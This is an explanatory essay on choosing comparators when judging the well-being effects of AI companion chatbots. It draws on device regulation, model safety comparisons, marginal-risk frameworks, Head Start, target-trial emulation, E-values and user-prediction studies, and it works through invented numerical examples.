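It gave the committee a hypothetical case in which a doctor recommends therapy to an adult with depression who doesn't want to see a therapist. The doctor then prescribes a chatbot that imitates a therapist. If the patient would never have gone to therapy, a chatbot that is worse than therapy could still leave them better off than no treatment. The committee also considered versions in which people could get the chatbot without a prescription, or in which the patient was a child. Each change brings in people with different alternatives, such as an adult who would have seen a therapist but finds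 an app easier.

Device law does allow comparison with alternatives. The FDA weighs a device's probable benefits against its probable risks, and its guidance includes the availability of other treatments as a factor. Many devices instead reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the FDA authorised a therapy chatbot, later ones might be able to use it as their comparator, and a weak first product would then mean a low standard for the later ones.

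Most companion apps avoid all this because their makers don't claim to treat anything. A chatbot might need clinical evidence if its maker advertised it for depression but not if the maker advertised it for company, even if lonely people used it the same way.

### Tests against last year's model

AI companies have begun to test whether their chatbots encourage *emotional reliance*, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot at the expense of other people or daily life. They usually compare a new model with their previous one.

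When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it published three such comparisons. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 97% of the new model's responses met the company's standards, compared with 50% for the earlier GPT-5, so unacceptable responses fell by 94%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 42% fewer unacceptable responses. In ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that such responses fell by about 80%. The same update can look like a modest improvement or a near-complete solution, depending on the baseline model, the conversations tested and who grades the responses.

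OpenAI then made emotional reliance a standard part of its safety tests. In November 2025, its system card for GPT-5.1 (the safety document that accompanies a new model) compared the model's scores with GPT-5's. Anthropic also uses an earlier model as the baseline when it tests conversations about suicide and self-harm. In long simulated conversations, it judged 86% of Claude Opus 4.5's responses appropriate, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1.

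Like the trials that compared versions of a chatbot, these tests can guide a decision about an update. They show whether the chatbot has got better at following the company's rules, though it may still be bad if the previous version was bad. They don't show whether its users see their friends more or feel less lonely.

Small declines can add up too. Suppose a company treats a drop of one percentage point as too small to matter, and each of its next ten models scores one point lower than the last. Every release passes, but the score falls from 97% to 87%. The company would detect the decline if it also compared each new model with a fixed early one.

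### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines *marginal risk* as the risk that a model adds beyond the risk from existing technology, such as web search. The paper is about the misuse of open models, whose weights anyone can download, and covers dangers such as bioweapons, scams and fake sexual images.

In the framework by Kapoor and colleagues, an assessor specifies the threat, then works out how large the risk already is without open models and what defences already exist. The assessor then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and remaining uncertainty. When they applied the framework to earlier studies, they found that most had skipped some of the steps. For example, a study might show that a model gives out dangerous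 biological information, but not check whether a quick search would turn up the same information.

In early 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helps people make a biological threat more than the internet alone does. It gave related tasks to 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among experts and 0.25 among students, and neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 is far weaker than today's models, so estimates of marginal risk have to be redone as models improve.

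The idea applies only partly to companions. A would-be attacker who gets a chatbot still has the search engine, so the chatbot can only add to what he can do. But a lonely person who gets a companion may stop doing something else, so the marginal effect can be good or bad. An assessor who looks only for added risk will miss any benefit.

Another problem arises when several products carry the same risk. If three chatbots all give out the same information about suicide methods, each company can claim that its own chatbot adds no risk because the information is available from the other two. All three claims might be true, yet a suicidal user would be safer if all three companies stopped providing it. The case of the traveller, the poisoner and the gunman has the same structure. A regulator who can set rules for the whole industry should compare today's products with a world in which every company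 has to comply.

### Whether to compare at all

There is a good case for holding children's products to *absolute standards*, which a product has to meet regardless of the alternatives. American law bans small parts in toys for children under three, and a toy maker can't avoid the ban by showing that toddlers would otherwise have put coins in their mouths. Adults are responsible for keeping both the small parts and the coins out of reach. Similarly, it is unacceptable for a chatbot to have sexual conversations with a 13-year-old, even if worse websites exist.

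Absolute standards also work when nobody knows what users would otherwise do. Suppose a companion leaves users at 5 out of 10, a hostile forum would leave them at 4, and time with friends would leave them at 7. The companion helps on average only if more than two-thirds of its users would otherwise be on the forum. A regulator who knows only that the share is between 30% and 90% can't tell whether the companion helps or harms. But a rule that raises the companion's score from 5 to 6 is an improvement whatever the share is, as long as it doesn't drive users away.

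Companies also have an incentive to choose a comparison that makes their product look good. The maker of a chatbot like the one in De Freitas's 15-minute experiment could truthfully advertise that it did much better than sitting alone, and leave out that it did no better than talking with a person. Absolute standards remove that choice, although somebody still has to decide where to set the threshold.

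The main argument against them is that people may turn to something worse. If a regulator required a score of 6 and the companion in the example couldn't reach it, users who switched to the forum would drop from 5 to 4. Something like this seems to have happened after the American flavour restrictions, though nobody knows whether it happened to the teenagers who lost access to Character.AI.

An absolute standard that applies only to companions also holds them to stricter requirements than their competitors. A teenager might get the same bad advice from a forum that no rating or law covers. Unless strict rules for apps sold as companions also apply to general-purpose chatbots, they could push users towards those chatbots, which may be safer or less safe.

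A ban is much more likely than most design rules to drive people to something worse. Few users would leave for a hostile forum because their chatbot stopped making them feel guilty for ending a conversation. Absolute standards are therefore easier to defend for features that a company can remove without losing the users who benefit from the product, while deciding whether to remove a whole product requires some estimate of where its users will go.

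It matters whether companies or regulators have to produce that estimate. A vape maker that wants credit for getting smokers off cigarettes must give the FDA evidence before it can legally sell its product, but companion makers are already selling theirs. If regulators had to prove that users would be better off without a companion before restricting it, the companies would benefit from the lack of data and have little reason to collect any.

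## How to make a comparison that can be defended

Other people need to be able to check any estimate of what companion users would otherwise do, whether a company or a regulator makes it. Economists have faced the same problem with Head Start, the American government's free preschool programme for poor children.

In 2002 researchers held a lottery among more than 4,000 applicants for places in Head Start, a preschool program. Children who were offered a place did better on tests at first, but the gains soon faded, and many people concluded that the program didn't work. Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, found that about a third of the children who attended because of the lottery would otherwise have gone to another preschool.

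Compared with this mix of alternatives, Head Start raised first-year test scores by about 0.25 SD. Kline and Walters found large gains for children who would have stayed at home, but no significant gain for those who would have gone to another preschool. If the true gain for those who would have gone to another preschool was zero, the children who would have stayed at home gained nearly 0.4 SD.

A parent with no other preschool nearby should look at the larger figure. A government deciding whether to add places should use the 0.25, as Kline and Walters argue, because some of the new children would come from other preschools. It should also count the money it saves when a child leaves another subsidised preschool. Counting those savings raised Head Start's ratio of benefits to costs from roughly one to nearly two. An assessment of AI companions could similarly miss that when a user gives up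 her place on a therapist's waiting list, somebody else moves up.

### Eight steps

Someone assessing an AI companion could proceed like this:

1. Name the decision. Launching, redesigning and withdrawing a companion each need a different comparator, so nobody can tell whether the comparator is right until they know what the assessment is for.
2. Divide users into groups with different alternatives. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 90% of the students in the Replika study by Maples and colleagues were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. What students in general do with a free evening is therefore a poor guide to what Replika users would do.
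3. List each group's alternatives, including a safer version of the same product. Otherwise a company can take credit for beating a bad forum while leaving in a fault it could fix. Knox and colleagues suggest one possible fix for users who feel guilty about abandoning a companion. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and moved out, which gave the relationship a happy ending.
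4. Estimate the diversion shares, as ranges if necessary. Experiments have measured where people's time goes when they lose Instagram, but there seem to be no such measurements for companions.
5. Choose the outcomes and the time span. A companion may relieve loneliness for an hour and affect friendships only after months. Knox and colleagues' list of possible harms also includes deception and reduced autonomy, which a well-being score could miss entirely.
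6. State the evidence for each number. A figure from a randomised trial and a guess look the same in a spreadsheet, and readers need to know which is which.
7. Find the values at which the verdict flips. Two people who disagree about a diversion share can then see whether their disagreement matters.
8. Report the worst-off group separately, because an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

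An assessor should settle the groups, outcomes and time span before looking at the results. With enough groups and outcomes to choose from, some will look good or bad just by chance.

### An invented companion

Every number in this example is invented. The scores are points of well-being relative to doing nothing, and the companion scores +0.5.

| What users would otherwise do | Share of users | Score | Share × score |
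|---|---|---|---|
| See people | 20% | +4 | +0.8 |
| Use social media | 30% | −1 | −0.3 |
| Use forums | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| All alternatives | 100% | | +0.5 |

The alternatives average +0.5, the same as the companion, so the net effect is zero. If only 10% of users would see people and 45% would do nothing, the alternatives average +0.1 and the net effect is +0.4. If 30% would see people and 25% would do nothing, the net effect is −0.4. The net effect changes from positive to negative when the share who would see people rises above 20%.

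The share of users who would otherwise see people matters much more than the other shares. Moving ten percentage points from social media to nothing changes the net effect by only 0.1. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore spend it on estimating how many users would see people. Even with a reliable way to measure what each user would have done, a random sample of 250 users would give a share of 20% only to within about five percentage points, leaving the net effect uncertain by 0.2 in either direction.

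Suppose the company could build a safer version that scores +1. If no users left, it would beat the current version by 0.5 points, whatever the diversion shares are. If more than a quarter left and they all went to social media, the average would fall below the current +0.5.

The overall net effect of zero could also hide large differences between users. Suppose half the users are well connected and half are isolated. Without the companion, 40% of the well-connected users would see people, but none of the isolated users would. In both groups, 30% would use social media, 15% would use forums and the rest would do nothing.

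| Users | Average of alternatives | Net effect, current version | Net effect, safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | +1.3 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Isolated | −0.3 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Everyone | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The current version helps isolated users and harms well-connected ones. The safer version is better for both, but well-connected users would still be better off without it. These conclusions assume that the companion has the same effect on both halves of the users, and that each alternative does too, which is unlikely.

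An assessor should report on both the users who start out worst off and the users the product harms most, because they are not always the same people. In this example, isolated users start out worse off but gain. A much smaller group could be in serious danger. If one user in a hundred scored −10 with the companion and the other 99 scored about +0.6, the average would still be +0.5.

### Writing down the ideal trial

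Randomised trials are the best source for scores like these, but few last long enough to show how a companion affects friendships. Researchers who must rely on observational data can reduce some of the errors by using a *target trial*, a framework that Miguel Hernán and James Robins proposed in 2016, as *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research* explains. They describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who could take part, what each group would do, when follow-up would start and which outcomes they would compare. They then follow that plan as closely as the data allow when they do their analysis.

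The choice of whom to compare can reverse a study's result. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which women already taking hormone therapy appeared to have less heart disease than women who weren't taking it. A later randomised trial found that starting hormone therapy increased the risk. Women who had developed heart disease soon after starting were less likely to be among the users in the first study, so the remaining users were unusually healthy. Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the first study's data, comparing women who were just starting hormone therapy with women who weren't, and also found an increased risk.

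In another of Hansford and colleagues' examples, people who had taken statins for more than four years had 77% lower odds of lung cancer than people who took none. But someone who died or fell ill in the second year could never count as a long-term user. When other researchers classified people by whether they started statins rather than how long they took them, the apparent protection disappeared.

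Companion studies can easily make the same mistake by leaving out people who quit. The study by Maples and colleagues left out students who had given up on Replika within a month. A survey of people who have used Character.AI for a year would miss those who left because they had made friends.

A target trial for AI companions might include lonely adults who have never used one. It would compare those who start this week with those who don't, follow everyone for six months from that week, and count people who quit after two days as starters. Folk and Dunn's repeated surveys of chatbot use and loneliness could partly support such an analysis. But the surveys were four months apart, so researchers couldn't tell whether someone became lonelier just before or just after she started using a chatbot.

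Researchers have used target trial emulation to study social activities that they can't assign to people. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* (2026) uses it to study churchgoing and well-being. But the method doesn't correct for differences that nobody measured. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that even the word "emulation" is too strong, because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment. That objection seems right for AI companions. A woman who downloads one the week her partner leaves differs from a woman who doesn't, and defining the starting date carefully doesn't remove that difference.

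### Comparing people who wanted the same thing

People who take a drug usually have a problem that people who don't take it lack, which biases comparisons between the two groups. Researchers call this *confounding by indication*. To reduce it, they often compare the drug with another treatment for the same condition, called an *active comparator*. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* recommends comparing people starting one treatment with similar people starting the other, and leaving out anyone who has recently used either.

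Research on GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. A 2024 study found more suicidal behaviour among obese patients who took the drugs than among untreated patients. *GLP-1 receptor agonists and risk of suicide or suicide attempts* (Stanislaus, Winther-Jensen and colleagues, 2026) instead compared Danes starting a GLP-1 drug with Danes starting one of two other kinds of diabetes drug. In the first year, the rate of suicide and suicide attempts in the GLP-1 group was 42% lower than in one comparison group and 7% lower than in the other, though the 7% difference could easily be due to chance.

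Stanislaus and colleagues found no sign that GLP-1 drugs increase the risk of suicide, which agrees with a review of 27 randomised trials that they cite. The 42% figure isn't strong evidence that the drugs prevent suicide, because it covers only the first year and rests on fewer than a hundred cases. Over three years the rates were 17% and 19% lower, and both differences could be due to chance. The 2024 result may have come from comparing people who sought treatment with people who didn't.

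For AI companions, an active comparator could be something else that lonely people take up, such as an online community or a dating app. People who start using these presumably want company too, so they should resemble companion users more than the general public does. The ChatGPT forum users in the Reddit study of Replika were not a very good active comparator, because many of them probably wanted help with work.

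Choosing an active comparator also changes the question the study answers. If companion users do as well as people who join an online community, both could still be worse than doing nothing. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a set of guidelines for drug research, recommends that researchers justify their comparators and notes that they can use more than one. If the result changes a lot between comparators, either the alternatives differ in their effects or confounding is affecting at least one comparison.

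### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Even a good comparator leaves some differences that nobody measured. *Sensitivity analysis* works out how large those differences would have to be to overturn the result. A common tool is the *E-value*, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* traces to Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding in 2016:

**E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))**

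RR is the risk ratio, which is how many times as common the outcome is in one group as in the other. In the first of Sun's vaping comparisons, the fully adjusted odds ratio for smoking in the past 30 days was 1.41. Few of the young people smoked, so we can treat this as a risk ratio, which gives an E-value of about 2.2. This means an unmeasured trait could explain the whole association if, after the researchers' adjustments, it was still linked to both vaping and smoking with risk ratios of at least 2.2 each. In Lee and colleagues' invented population, the trait was linked to both with risk ratios of more than 3.

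Researchers can also calculate approximate E-values for well-being scores, as in *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* (2026). By the usual conversion, a difference of 0.1 SD is equivalent to a risk ratio of about 1.1, which gives an E-value of about 1.4. Chronic illness could easily make someone 1.4 times as likely to take up a companion and 1.4 times as likely to be unhappy, and that could be enough to explain the whole difference. An observational study that finds a difference of this size is therefore weak evidence that companions do harm or good, however many people took part.

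An E-value can't show whether a hidden trait of the required strength exists, so someone who knows the subject still has to judge how plausible one is. Many researchers don't make this judgment. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) discusses a sample of 69 papers, 52 of which didn't mention unmeasured confounding.

### Asking users what they would have done

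The cheapest way to estimate diversion shares is to ask companion users what they would do without their companion. Unfortunately, people may be bad at predicting this. Tam, Jimenez-Mendoza and colleagues (2023), in *Responses to Real-World and Hypothetical E-Cigarette Flavor Bans Among US Young Adults*, asked some young vapers what they had done when shops stopped selling flavoured vapes. They asked others what they would do under a national ban. These are the answers of people who vaped but didn't smoke, who could choose more than one:

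| Response | Predicted under a national ban | Reported after a real restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep vaping | 60.8% | 85.9% |
| Smoke cigarettes or other burned tobacco | 20.9% | 12.5% |
| Quit all tobacco and vaping | 34.5% | 5.3% |

More than a third of smokers asked about a national ban expected to quit everything, but only about one in twenty smokers who had faced a restriction said they had done so. Part of the gap may arise because the two groups were different people and a national ban would be harder to get around than a state one. *A Longitudinal Study of Perceptions of the Massachusetts Menthol Ban*, a small study that followed the same smokers before and after the ban, found a closer match between what people expected and what they did. Six expected to stop or cut down, and eight did.

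Judging an effect in hindsight isn't much easier than predicting it. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox compared participants' opinions of how much an American job training programme had helped them with estimates of its effect from a randomised experiment. The opinions were unrelated to the estimates, but they were related to how well people were doing afterwards and how much they had improved. Participants seem to have credited the programme with changes that might have happened anyway.

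Companion users could do the same. Someone who downloads a companion after a breakup and feels better by spring may sincerely believe she would still be miserable without it. Her opinion matters for other reasons, since she knows whether the companion annoyed her or made her feel guilty, but she has never lived through that spring without it. Researchers would do better to observe what people do when they lose access. For example, they could add questions about that evening's activities to daily surveys like those Zhao and colleagues sent to people who had given up ChatGPT.

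### Comparing with an ideal, or with the worst

In the invented example, a critic could compare the companion with an evening with friends and report that it leaves people 3.5 points worse off. The company could compare it with social media and report that it leaves them 1.5 points better off. Both calculations would be correct, but both reports would be misleading because the product's net effect is zero.

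In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) used the term "nirvana" approach for the mistake of comparing a real, flawed arrangement with an ideal one that nobody can have. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his list of the fallacies it encourages: that the grass is greener elsewhere, that lunch is free and that people could be different. A critic of AI companions would commit all three by assuming that human company is always kind, that providing it takes no resources and that shy people would become outgoing if the app disappeared.

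Demsetz did not object to using an ideal as a standard, as long as one measures every real option against it. In the example, the companion falls 3.5 points short of seeing people, doing nothing falls 4 short and social media falls 5 short. Failing to measure every option this way is an easy mistake, and Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz's own earlier article on property rights is a perfect example of it.

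Some social media research also assumes an optimistic alternative. *Impact of excessive social media use on adolescent depression and its consequences* (2025) simulates what would have happened in France if teenagers had replaced half an hour of social media a day with half an hour of exercise. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much exercise might help, but it would be a poor forecast of what happens when teenagers lose social media, since people who gave up Instagram before the 2020 election just used other apps more.

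Companies can dismiss any better alternative to an AI companion by calling it "nirvana", an unrealistic ideal. A texting scheme for lonely students, for example, belongs on a university's list of alternatives even if nobody has set one up yet.

The opposite mistake is to choose the worst alternative to make the product look good. Drug trials can have a similar problem. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* reviews company-funded trials that tested newer antipsychotics against each other. The results in its title form a circle, so they cannot be a real ranking of the drugs. Even a properly randomised trial can favour the sponsor's drug, for example if it gives patients an unsuitable dose of the rival drug. Comparing an AI companion with sitting alone favours the companion in much the same way.

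The best protection against both mistakes is to publish the result for each alternative as well as the weighted average. Anyone who thinks the shares are wrong can then recalculate the average with their own.

### Plans in advance and access to data

Researchers who *preregister* a study publish their comparator, outcomes and planned analysis before they see the results. This makes it harder to test a companion against four alternatives and report only the one it beat. It also helps readers interpret surprising findings, which are more convincing if the researchers planned to look for them. One example comes from a further analysis in the preregistered trial that compared Replika with word games. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had more effect on their dealings with other people.

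A preregistered comparator can still be a bad one. For example, a company could announce in advance that it will compare its companion with sitting alone, and then do so. Researchers should therefore explain in the published plan which decision the trial is for and why people facing that decision would have the chosen alternative.

Companies could also help by sharing data. They know when each user started, how long they talk and whether they left after a design change, which is most of the data on companion use that a target trial needs. They can also randomly give some users a safer version and see how many leave. Outside researchers have to ask volunteers for their data. Zhao and colleagues used conversation histories from their participants. In the word-game trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, researchers waited until the end to ask for permission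 to collect chats, so that participants would talk to Replika more naturally. People who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse.

Researchers could learn a lot about diversion from the dates and times of users' conversations alone, without reading the contents, which users have good reason to keep private. No company's records show what its users do when they aren't using the app, so somebody has to ask them. If a companion went down for an evening, researchers who knew which users normally talk to it at that hour could message a random sample of those who had agreed to take part and ask what they were doing instead.
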